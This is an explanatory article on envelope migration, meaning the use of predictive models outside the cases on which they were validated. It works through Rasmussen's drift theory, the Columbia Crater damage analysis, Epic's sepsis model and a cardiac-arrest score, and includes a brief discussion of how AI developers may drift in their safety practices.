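# Envelope migration: using a model beyond the population on which it was validated

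## Rasmussen's migration model and the idea of a validated envelope

Envelope migration is the gradual shift in a predictive model's use away from the cases on which people tested it, while the model itself stays the same. A predictive model here is any procedure that takes a description of a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as an equation fitted to laboratory data, a physical simulation or a program trained on past records. To validate a model, people run it on cases whose outcomes they already know and measure how far its estimates miss. The error they find holds for cases like those in the test but is only a guess for others. When a model works well, people start using it on those other cases too.

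The usual explanation for this kind of movement comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) used the term "migration" for the drift of everyday work toward the limits of safe operation. He argued that ordinary pressures to reduce cost and effort cause this drift, even when nobody is reckless.

### The space of work and its boundaries

Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark first designed control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records soon led the group to study the plants' operators, then the managers, and eventually lawmakers. Accident reviews often concluded that human error was a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen thought this explained very little, because people at work practically never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can strike simply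 by working according to the rules. Whoever writes an instruction cannot foresee all the local conditions and usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several under way at once. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice, but this does not explain how the practice developed.

Rasmussen modeled his alternative on thermodynamics. A physicist can describe a gas by its boundary conditions and the gradients across it, without following each molecule. Rasmussen wanted to describe work at that level.

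A job fixes certain goals but leaves open which methods to use, in what order, when, and with how much checking. The possible ways of working form a space enclosed by three boundaries. The first is the boundary of economic failure, beyond which the organisation cannot cover its costs. The second is the boundary of unacceptable workload, beyond which staff cannot or will not keep up. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance (the safety boundary, for short), beyond which people can lose control of the process they are running.

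Two gradients act inside this space. A gradient is a steady slope along which each way of working is slightly preferable to the one next to it. Managers supply a cost gradient, which pushes work away from economic failure, and workers discover for themselves an effort gradient, which pushes work away from excessive workload. There is no equally steady push away from the safety boundary.

People find these slopes by adjusting their work to small daily changes in local conditions. Rasmussen compares the resulting variation to the "Brownian movements" of gas molecules, which are random and have no overall direction. But people are likely to keep the variations that save time or money and drop those that take more of either. Over time, the random search becomes a systematic migration toward the safety boundary, since both slopes lead there. If people cross the boundary and cannot reverse the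 crossing, an accident may follow.

Eight years later Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and added that nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, because only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. Organisations therefore keep to a marginal boundary somewhere inside it, which is a social norm about how far one may go. When someone crosses the norm and nothing bad happens, the norm tends to move outward. A well-publicised accident pulls it back in a single step, after which the slow outward movement can begin again. Working further out can feel normal to the people doing it. In one of the paper's cases, hospital staff routinely started operations before the intensive care bed the patient would need afterwards was free, expecting one to come free in time. One day the patient who was due to leave intensive care deteriorated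 and stayed, and the staff had to cancel an operation when their own patient was already under anaesthetic.

### Why the movement stays hidden

Designers of hazardous systems rely on defence in depth, meaning several independent protections, so that no single fault causes harm. Rasmussen saw that this also removes the feedback that would otherwise keep people away from the boundary. If one protection lapses and the others hold, the system behaves as before, so the person who let it lapse sees a benefit and no harm. Protections therefore tend to decay together over the years, each for its own local reason, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident.

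In an earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen contrasted operating a well-defended plant with driving through Paris in the rush hour. Drivers survive because they can see the effects of their slips immediately and correct them. In a well-defended plant, an error can stay hidden for months, and the longer it does, the more likely it is that another error will occur in the meantime. He concluded that finding and correcting hidden errors sooner would improve safety more than reducing the number of errors people make.

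Rasmussen's worked example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized soon afterwards. Some factors in his causal tree of the accident affected the ship's stability: equipment added by a shipyard, the original stability analysis, the excess loads that truck companies routinely brought aboard, and excess passenger numbers. Others affected docking and the crew, including the different berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the ship's transfer to the Zeebrugge route, time pressure from operations management, standing orders, and the crew's working patterns. People in vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and operation made these decisions at different times, each trying to be cost-effective in their own department. The captain could not see how much margin their combined decisions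 had left.

The tree is good evidence that the boundary for one person depends on the decisions of others. It is weaker evidence of drift, because it shows the contributing decisions side by side and doesn't show a practice moving step by step over time. Rasmussen warns that causal trees are only records of particular cases.

Aviation provides a better record of the movement. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker (2004) uses the phrase "drift into failure" for a slow, incremental movement of operations toward the edge of their safety envelope, and traces one example through three decades of maintenance schedules. In January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80, crashed into the Pacific after the trim system in its tail failed. On this aircraft, a nut that travels along a threaded jackscrew sets the angle of the horizontal tail, and the nut's thread wears away without grease.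 Mechanics guard against this by greasing the assembly and measuring the play between nut and screw, which shows how far the thread has worn, but both jobs came to be done less often.

| Year | Greasing, flight hours between jobs | Wear check, flight hours between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice, 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
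| 1991 | 1,200 | |
| 1994 | 1,600 | |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (every 8 months) | about 9,550 |

Each step in the table is small, and several were side effects of reorganising the larger inspections that included the two jobs. The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear check. People compared each new interval with the previous one, which had worked, and hardly at all with the basis for the original figure. Within a year of the first flights, the manufacturer had heard of thread wear well beyond what it had predicted, which was an early warning about that basis. Yet nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so there was no series of measurements to show the trend. At the aircraft's last check, in 1997, the play was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. After several shift changes and a second, more favourable measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service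 with the same parts.

Dekker says the cause is an imbalance in feedback. The saving from a longer interval is immediate and easy to measure, but nobody can say how much the longer interval reduces safety. Each uneventful period then seems to prove that the extension was sound, although the outcome may be due more to chance than to the decision.

This history and the one of Zeebrugge are open to an obvious objection, because investigators write such histories only after an accident. Airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals, and many of those extensions must be safe, but no one writes them up as drift. Accident cases can therefore show that this gradual movement occurs and what it looks like to the people involved, but not what proportion of cases end badly.

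### Simulating the drift

An experiment would help, but there is no good way to run one. *Sociotechnical approaches to workplace safety* points out that nobody could cut an oil refinery's staff in stages while raising its output to see how safety changes, and that a laboratory study would leave out most of the relevant context. Some researchers have simulated the process instead.

In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears turned the theory into a system dynamics model, a set of quantities that change over time and feed back on one another. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) built on this model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* and explained its construction. The model has a single vertical axis, on which higher means safer. Morrison and Wears merged the economic and workload boundaries into one efficiency boundary at the upper end.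 The safety boundary is near the bottom, with the marginal boundary a little above it. The organisation's current way of working is a point between the efficiency and safety boundaries. Efficiency pressure pushes this point down, and safety pressure pushes it up.

The marginal boundary and the efficiency boundary both shift with experience, creating two self-reinforcing loops. If the boundaries were fixed, the two pressures could balance and the operating point would stay roughly in place. Suppose that operations dip below the marginal boundary and no accident follows. The organisation accepts the new position and lowers the marginal boundary. The operating point is then comfortably above the boundary again, so safety pressure slackens and the point sinks further. Meanwhile, people get used to the more efficient way of working, so the efficiency boundary also moves down and the downward pressure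 increases.

Morrison and Wears report that their simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen had described, including long spells of operation close to the margin. This is useful because a theory set out in words may not imply what its author believes it does, and here the assumptions, once written as equations, do generate the drift. But agreement with Rasmussen's description does not show whether any actual shipping company or hospital behaves as the equations describe, how fast it would drift if it did, or where its boundary lies.

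The results of Nizar and colleagues need the same caution. They also treated workload separately, and they compared two versions of a shipping company. In one, managers ashore did not know how far crews at sea departed from expected practice, and in the other they knew and acted on it. Across 100 runs of each version, the average number of accidents over fifteen simulated years was 13.1 without the knowledge and 7.8 with it. For shorter periods the reduction was between 35 and 42 per cent. However, the quantities have no units and their values are assumed, not based on data from real ships, so the reduction of about 40 per cent comes from the chosen values. It is more believable that the knowledge reduces accidents, though this result depends partly on the assumption that informed managers will use what they know.

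### Making the boundary visible

If ordinary pressures cause the drift, a wider safety margin will not last long. Rasmussen cites road traffic studies which found that people adapted to antilock brakes and separate bicycle paths in ways that offset the intended gain. A redesign can even make things worse if it reduces the room people have to recover or makes the loss of control more abrupt. Safety campaigns do counter the drift, but only while they continue.

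Rasmussen recommends identifying the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, making them visible to the people doing the work, and letting those people learn to cope near them. He thinks this can also save money, since operating close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably. As of 1997, he writes, engineers could work out the boundaries by predictive risk analysis for tightly designed systems such as power plants, but how to do so for looser kinds of work was still a research question.

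Rasmussen's remarks on risk analysis come closest to the problem of validated models. A risk analysis is a predictive model that combines a description of a plant with assumptions about its operation and maintenance to yield a probability of disaster. In the earlier paper, Rasmussen complained that people typically used such an analysis only to get the plant accepted, and not to guide its operation afterwards. He wanted operators to treat the assumptions as specifications and check them throughout the plant's life. Since no manager can reread the safety report before every decision, he proposed support systems that would alert decision makers when the plant no longer met the assumptions. In 1997 he attributed most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems to operation "outside the predicted preconditions for safe operation" during periods of heavy competitive pressure.

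### From working practice to predictive models

Rasmussen writes about the behaviour of people and organisations, and he calls the limit a "boundary". His 1997 paper does not use the word "envelope". Cook and Rasmussen use it for the three boundaries together, and Dekker writes of a safety envelope. None of these works is about a predictive model that people apply to cases unlike those it was tested on. Applying the theory to such models is a later extension that needs some terms of its own.

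In an invented example, a sawmill uses a formula that takes a spruce beam's length, thickness, density and moisture and predicts the load at which the beam will break. To test the formula, engineers broke 400 air-dried beams, all between two and four metres long, and compared the actual breaking loads with the predictions.

| Term | Meaning | At the sawmill |
|---|---|---|
| Validated population | The set of cases, with known outcomes, on which people measured the model's accuracy | The 400 broken beams |
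| Validated envelope | The region of inputs and conditions for which the validated population gives evidence of accuracy | Air-dried spruce beams of two to four metres, within the tested range of thickness, density and moisture |
| Distribution shift | Any difference between the distribution of the cases in the test and that of the cases the model now meets | Half the test beams were under three metres; nine in ten of this year's orders are |
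| Covariate shift | A change in which inputs occur, with the relation between input and outcome unchanged | Customers start to order six-metre beams, and wood breaks according to the same laws as before |
| Concept shift | A change in the relation between input and outcome, which can happen with the inputs looking the same | A fungus weakens the timber without altering any of the four measurements |

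Let *x* stand for the inputs and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of cases is p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y* | *x*), where p(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs and p(*y* | *x*) is the distribution of outcomes for a given input. A change in either factor is a distribution shift. It is called covariate shift if only p(*x*) changes and concept shift if p(*y* | *x*) changes. Both factors can change at once.

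The population is a recorded set of 400 beams, and the envelope is an inference from it. Somebody has to judge that results for beams of 3.1 and 3.3 metres also cover one of 3.2 metres, and that the tested range of density is wide enough to be useful. Two competent engineers might set the envelope's limits differently, which is one reason to write them down beforehand. Makers of automated vehicles do this when they specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work safely.

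Not every distribution shift takes use outside the envelope, either. A run of short beams changes the average error, perhaps for the better, but each beam is still of a kind that the engineers tested. The six-metre beams are outside the envelope. The infected beams are harder to classify. Their four measurements fall in the middle of the tested range, but the test results are not a reliable guide to them, because the engineers tested only sound timber and that condition no longer holds. An envelope defined only by input ranges would wrongly include these beams.

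Envelope migration at the mill might begin when someone asks for a beam of 4.2 metres. The clerk uses the formula because there is no other and the difference is small. The beam holds. The next request is for 4.5 metres, and within a few years the mill is quoting for six. Both of Rasmussen's gradients are present, since breaking another hundred long beams costs money and typing a number into an existing formula takes no effort. Feedback is missing too, because builders load a roof beam to only a fraction of its strength. This safety factor works like one of Rasmussen's layered defences, so a prediction could be wrong by a third and nobody would find out. The same pattern has occurred where much more was at stake, for instance in the damage model that engineers ran for the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

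The analogy fails in one respect, though. Rasmussen's safety boundary is set by the physical process, and people who cross it lose control whether or not anyone has studied it. The edge of a validated envelope depends on what people have tested. The prediction for a six-metre beam may be excellent, somewhat off or dangerously wrong, and nobody can tell which from the 400 tests. If a model is in use outside its envelope, its known error figure no longer applies, but its predictions are not necessarily wrong.

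Engineers have to change the plant or the ship to shift the safety boundary, but they can sometimes extend a validated envelope without changing the formula, by breaking some longer beams and finding that it still holds. Good outcomes also provide different evidence in the two cases. A ferry's safe return shows that it did not lose control on that voyage, whereas a roof staying up shows only that the beam was strong enough for the snow so far, and hardly anything about whether the predicted breaking load was correct. Uses outside the envelope become evidence about the model only if somebody measures the outcome it predicted and compares the measurement with the prediction.

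Rasmussen's account of risk analysis already includes this second kind of limit. A plant that no longer meets the assumptions of its analysis may run smoothly for years, well inside its physical limits, but the calculated risk that justified accepting it no longer applies. If people keep relying on that figure, they may take the plant over the safety boundary with no warning from the analysis. The sawmill's customers face the same danger if they trust a six-metre beam because of tests on beams of up to four metres.

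## How a validated model comes to be used outside its envelope

During the last flight of the space shuttle *Columbia*, engineers used a damage model far outside its envelope. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recorded who ran it, what inputs they used, and how they interpreted the result. This was a single event, but the accuracy of two medical models, one for sepsis and one for cardiac arrest, has been measured across many thousands of outcomes.

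### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

About 80 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Launch films showed the impact but not the damage, so engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the damage over the following weekend with a program called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside.

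Crater descends from an equation that engineers developed in 1966, during the Apollo programme, for impacts by micrometeoroids. Between 1979 and 1985 they modified it for shuttle tiles:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V\*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ_P are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, and V is the component of its velocity perpendicular to the surface. V\* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. In a correction to its report, the board clarified that 0.45 is an exponent on L/d. For two projectiles of the same shape, density and speed, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter. Nobody had checked whether this holds for large debris.

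The tests behind the formula used ice in 1978 and sprayed-on foam in 1979 and 1999. No projectile was larger than three cubic inches, and each hit a single tile, not a group of tiles as installed on the shuttle. Engineers did not test larger pieces because they did not believe that such debris could ever hit the shuttle. The larger of the Boeing analysts' two size estimates from the films was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece. The board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times.

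| Quantity | Validated range | *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter, d | 0.4–2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Density of debris | 1–3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 |
| Volume of debris | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 |
| Type of tile | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 |

Anyone checking the formula's inputs one at a time would have found the ratio L/d, the density and the velocity in range. The ratio is particularly misleading because a large block can have the same proportions as a small one. Diameter was over its limit by only a factor of three, but the amount of foam exceeded that in any test by a much larger factor. Even the stated range for diameter allowed pieces larger than any tested. A cylinder two inches wide and two inches long falls within it, yet has about twice the volume of the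 largest test piece.

The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and Boeing's certification, but had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it on this piece of foam. Until this flight, more experienced colleagues in Huntington Beach, California, had performed or overseen the Crater analyses. Boeing finished transferring that work to Houston in the month of the flight, and the engineer did not consult the Huntington Beach colleagues.

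Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tiles were thick, which would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had predicted deeper penetration in the calibration tests than the engineers measured, so the team considered it conservative. The team also assumed that the debris would stop at the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which the formula does not account for.

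The first reason relies on tests of much smaller debris. Those tests showed that Crater usually overpredicted the depth of damage for debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but the team needed it to overpredict at about 1,200 cubic inches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, Crater predicted damage more than three inches deep in places where the tile was less than two inches thick, so the prediction had to be too high by over an inch for the tile to hold. No test at that size showed how large the error was, or even whether Crater overpredicted at all. A model's known bias, like its error figure, is a result of validation and holds only inside the validated envelope.

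The evidence was limited even within the tested range. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who had led a 1990 study of the risks of tile damage, told the newspaper that Boeing had judged Crater conservative from "a very small number of samples". The team's second reason rested on the structure of the tile, not on Crater's record. It could have been correct, but the board found that the team had no theoretical or experimental validation for it.

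The board considers Crater's precision outside its limits unknown, so neither the model's alarming prediction nor the reassurance was a sound estimate, and the engineers needed to look at the wing. They asked for images of it in orbit, but managers never obtained any. When the team reported to management on 24 January, it gave no quantified range of uncertainty.

The part that failed was the leading edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, not the tiles. For the leading edge, the analysts used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the one scenario in which the foam hit the leading edge had an angle of 21 degrees. The team judged that the foam would not penetrate even at that angle because foam is less dense than ice. *Columbia* broke up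 during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded that the foam had critically damaged the leading edge, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

The formula's prediction of damage to the leading edge was therefore correct, and the engineers should not have discounted it, though a single impact cannot show that the formula was accurate at that size. The accident did not test Crater's prediction for the tiles.

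### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to a severe infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted the model.

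Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis by combining federal surveillance criteria with a definition based on diagnosis codes and signs of inflammation and organ failure, and found it in 2,552 stays, about 7 per cent.

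The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It still raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model caught 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group for whom a warning would have been most useful.

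The researchers changed what they were measuring as well as the hospital, so the fall to 0.63 cannot be attributed to the new hospital alone. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong; the two groups had defined sepsis and its onset differently. The definition can matter even when a model is not moved to a new site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested a model that a health system in the north-eastern United States had trained locally, and its discrimination, precision and warning time all varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

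The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that isolated the effect of timing. Researchers used the scores of 77,000 adults to calculate the same probability at different stages of care. It was 87 per cent for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62 per cent for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent, barely better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs, such as tests and treatments, reflect clinicians' own concern about sepsis. If so, the model ranks patients well mainly once their doctors are already worried, which is of little use as an early warning.

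In 2022 Epic released a second version, a different type of model that each hospital can fine-tune by adjusting the parameters using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The third column below gives the score at which alerts would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and the last gives the share of patients above that score who had sepsis.

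| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and its AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The earlier Michigan study had found a weakness here, so this is a real improvement. However, the AUCs in the table count each patient's stay as one result. When the researchers counted every score from the whole stay separately, the AUCs were only 0.72 to 0.83.

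The thresholds matter more in practice. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, even though both sites had fine-tuned the model. All four sites had fine-tuned it, so the study provides no evidence about hospitals that run the model without fine-tuning. The study also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using their scores. At Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model.

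### A cardiac-arrest score in Germany and Asia

The sepsis studies changed several things at once, so a score for cardiac arrest is a simpler example of what can go wrong at a new site. In *ROSC after cardiac arrest*, Gräsner, Meybohm and colleagues (2011) used 5,471 German cases of cardiac arrest outside hospital to predict the return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), meaning that the heart starts pumping again. Many patients whose hearts restart die later.

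The RACA score estimates the probability of return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) after cardiac arrest as P = 1/(1 + e^(−X)). X is a constant plus a weight for each feature of the case, such as +0.6 if a lay person saw the collapse, −1.1 if the heart shows no electrical activity, and −0.04 for every minute until professionals arrive. On 2,218 later German cases, the score predicted a ROSC rate of 43.7 per cent, and the actual rate was 43.8 per cent.

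Liu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the ROSC after cardiac arrest (RACA) score*, applied the RACA score to records from seven Asian countries and territories, from Japan to the United Arab Emirates, where the rate of return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC) was 8.2 per cent. The score separated likely from unlikely recoveries (discrimination) about as well as it had in Germany, but its probabilities were wrong (calibration). The fit improved greatly once the researchers changed the score's constant.

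Both results can be true because AUC depends only on the order of patients. Lowering the constant in the formula reduces every patient's X by the same amount, so every probability falls but the order stays the same. For a prediction to drop from 43.8 per cent to 8.2 per cent, X must fall by about 2.2. The constant need not account for all of this, because the Asian cases also differed in features that the score already includes, such as how often somebody witnessed the collapse. Part of the change was therefore covariate shift, and the rest was concept shift, because cases with the same recorded inputs had different chances of recovery.

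A hospital might not avoid the problem by borrowing models only from places with similar outcome rates. In *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023) collected results from Europe. Two validations with ROSC rates of 44 and 50 per cent, close to the German figure, found poor calibration in some groups of patients, while one with a rate of 28 per cent found good calibration. They recommend testing a model on the population it is meant for and usually building a new one for a different population.

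The evidence on new local models is mixed, and geography alone is a poor guide to whether a case is inside the envelope. *Development and validation of an interpretable prehospital return of spontaneous circulation (P-ROSC)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a score built from cases in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. It reached an AUC of 0.806 on the most recent cases from those places, against 0.773 for the German score. But in *External validation of three scores for predicting prehospital return of spontaneous circulation* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the two scores had almost identical AUCs on patients from two Taiwanese hospital branches (0.755 for the Asian score and 0.758 for the German one), and the German score was better calibrated.

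### Four routes out of the envelope

In these cases, models come to be used outside their envelopes because they are given new users, sites or purposes, or because the world changes. Several of these causes can occur together, as they did with Crater.

New users are the least obvious of the four, because a formula gives the same answer whoever types in the numbers. But knowing a model's limits can depend partly on experience, so after a change of staff, the new users may not know when to avoid using it. The board thought the Houston team's training was of high quality, but found that the team did not yet understand the theory behind Crater as well as a more senior team would. Nobody can say whether the Huntington Beach engineers would have rejected the result or refused to run the program.

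When a model moves to a new site, the patients can differ even though the form on the screen looks the same. The 2026 sepsis study also gives the clearest evidence of this for the first version of Epic's model, which the four health systems kept running in the background. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those systems under a single definition of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across earlier external validations, which used differing methods. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives some of the reasons, summarising a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The comparison cannot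 show which of these features is responsible, because it covers only nine hospitals and the features tend to occur together.

A new purpose can take a model outside its envelope while every input stays in range. Engineers normally used Crater before launch to judge whether small debris such as ice threatened the shuttle. *Columbia*'s last flight was the first on which they used it with the shuttle already in orbit. The leading-edge formula was originally a design aid for choosing panel thickness. Overestimating damage is acceptable in design because it only makes the panel heavier than necessary, but the analysts in 2003 needed to know whether one particular impact had made a hole.

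The cardiac-arrest score is a subtler example, because whether to adjust its constant depends on how the score is used. It was meant for comparing emergency services, not for making decisions during a resuscitation. If a service achieves ROSC in 8 per cent of cases but the score predicts far more, someone comparing services may want to see that gap, since it could point to a weakness in care. For a doctor estimating a particular patient's chances, the same gap is an error in the prediction.

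Conditions can also change while the users, site and purpose stay the same. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the sepsis model's alerts in the first wave of the pandemic. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and reduced their patient numbers by 35 per cent, yet total daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, or more than twice as many alerts per patient. Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported that the volume felt untenable. The increase shows that the mix of patients had changed abruptly, although nobody had altered the model. It does not prove that the model had become less accurate, because the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed attention.

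A model can change the outcomes it predicts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis that researchers later use to check the alert. The model may then seem more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues raised this concern about their own study, though they found that sepsis rates at the four health systems had not changed noticeably after the new version was introduced.

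### Gradual drift or a single jump

In 2003, the volume of debris analyzed with Crater went from 3 cubic inches to well over 1,000 in one weekend. The board records no use of the program on intermediate volumes such as 10 or 100 cubic inches, so the case does not fit Rasmussen's account of drift by many small steps.

Gradual changes in the organisation around a model can make a sudden jump outside its envelope seem reasonable. The board found that shuttle managers had, over the years, "gradually become inured" to foam coming off the tank. During the flight Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, summarised the argument for flying again after an earlier loss of foam: no damage had threatened a flight in 112 flights, so there was no added risk. Ham called this rationale "lousy", but her team still treated the strike on *Columbia* as no threat to safety. Crater also took less effort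 to use than the alternatives. It gave an answer quickly, whereas Boeing and NASA had not approved the more general impact programs because checking those against test data would take too long.

The spread of the sepsis model is harder to classify. For each hospital, adoption was a jump from no model one day to scoring every patient the next, but across the country the model's use spread step by step beyond the three health systems in the original data. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them locally. This is what we would expect from Rasmussen's gradients when a model comes from the supplier of the record system and a local study takes time and staff. But none of these studies examined how hospitals made the decision, so it remains a guess that uneventful use in one hospital made the next one less careful.

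The other two examples are jumps. The pandemic changed the mix of patients within weeks. The researchers who applied the cardiac-arrest score in Asia did so deliberately, and they found the faulty constant by comparing the score's predictions with known outcomes.

None of these cases documents a model whose inputs crept outward over several years. This does not show that such creep is rare, because an input 400 times too large is easy to recognise afterwards, while a slow change can be detected only if somebody keeps the inputs and compares them with the original test cases.

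*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations that develop AI may be drifting in a similar way. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to treat a breach of safety norms as normal because it keeps ending without disaster. The paper draws four mechanisms from the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. These are pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep safety information from the people who decide, and outside oversight that loses its independence.

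Of the three cases, the 737 MAX most resembles a stretched envelope. Boeing first intended its flight-control software, MCAS, for rare situations in which the plane's nose pointed steeply upward. Engineers then expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment. Barkett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI companies, where people treat good benchmark results and an uneventful release as evidence of safety, and each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable system.

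Their paper does not measure drift in any AI company. They describe its contribution as "conceptual rather than empirical" and acknowledge that the signs they point to, such as revised safety policies and departures of safety researchers, are also consistent with organisations learning and adapting. All three of their cases ended in disaster, a weakness shared by the accident histories that Dekker and Rasmussen used.

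One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to code each revision of a company's safety policy as stricter or more permissive and compare the dates with outside events. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If it is drifting, they should become more permissive over time and follow moves by competitors. The necessary revision histories are already public. But the test would track written policies, and the drift at NASA was not in the written procedures. Those procedures required engineers to give any unusual debris strike special scrutiny. The engineers followed them in classifying the strike on *Columbia* as unusual, but then analysed it with Crater.

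## Why predictions become unreliable outside the envelope

The first sepsis model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, even though the model itself was unchanged. This can happen because a model's measured error is an average over a population of cases, so it depends on the population as well as the model.

Let the loss on a case be some measure of how wrong the prediction is, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Let R(*x*) be the average loss over all cases with input *x*. If p(*x*) is again how often each input occurs, then

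average loss = Σ p(*x*) · R(*x*),

where the sum runs over all inputs. (For squared differences, the square root of this average is the root mean square error, or RMSE, a typical size of the model's error.) Even with the model fixed, covariate shift can change the average through p(*x*), and concept shift can change it through R(*x*).

### Three causes of a change in error

Suppose the sawmill's formula predicts breaking load with an average error of 5 per cent for thick beams and 15 per cent for thin ones. If 80 per cent of the test beams were thick, the average error in the test was 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 per cent. If customers order thick and thin beams equally, the average error will be 10 per cent. The formula is as accurate as before for each thickness, but a larger share of the beams are thin. All of these beams are inside the envelope, and engineers who kept the test errors for each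 thickness could have calculated the 10 per cent figure in advance.

They could not do this for six-metre beams, because they have not measured R(*x*) at that length. For the beams weakened by fungus, they have a measurement, but it comes from sound timber, so it no longer applies.

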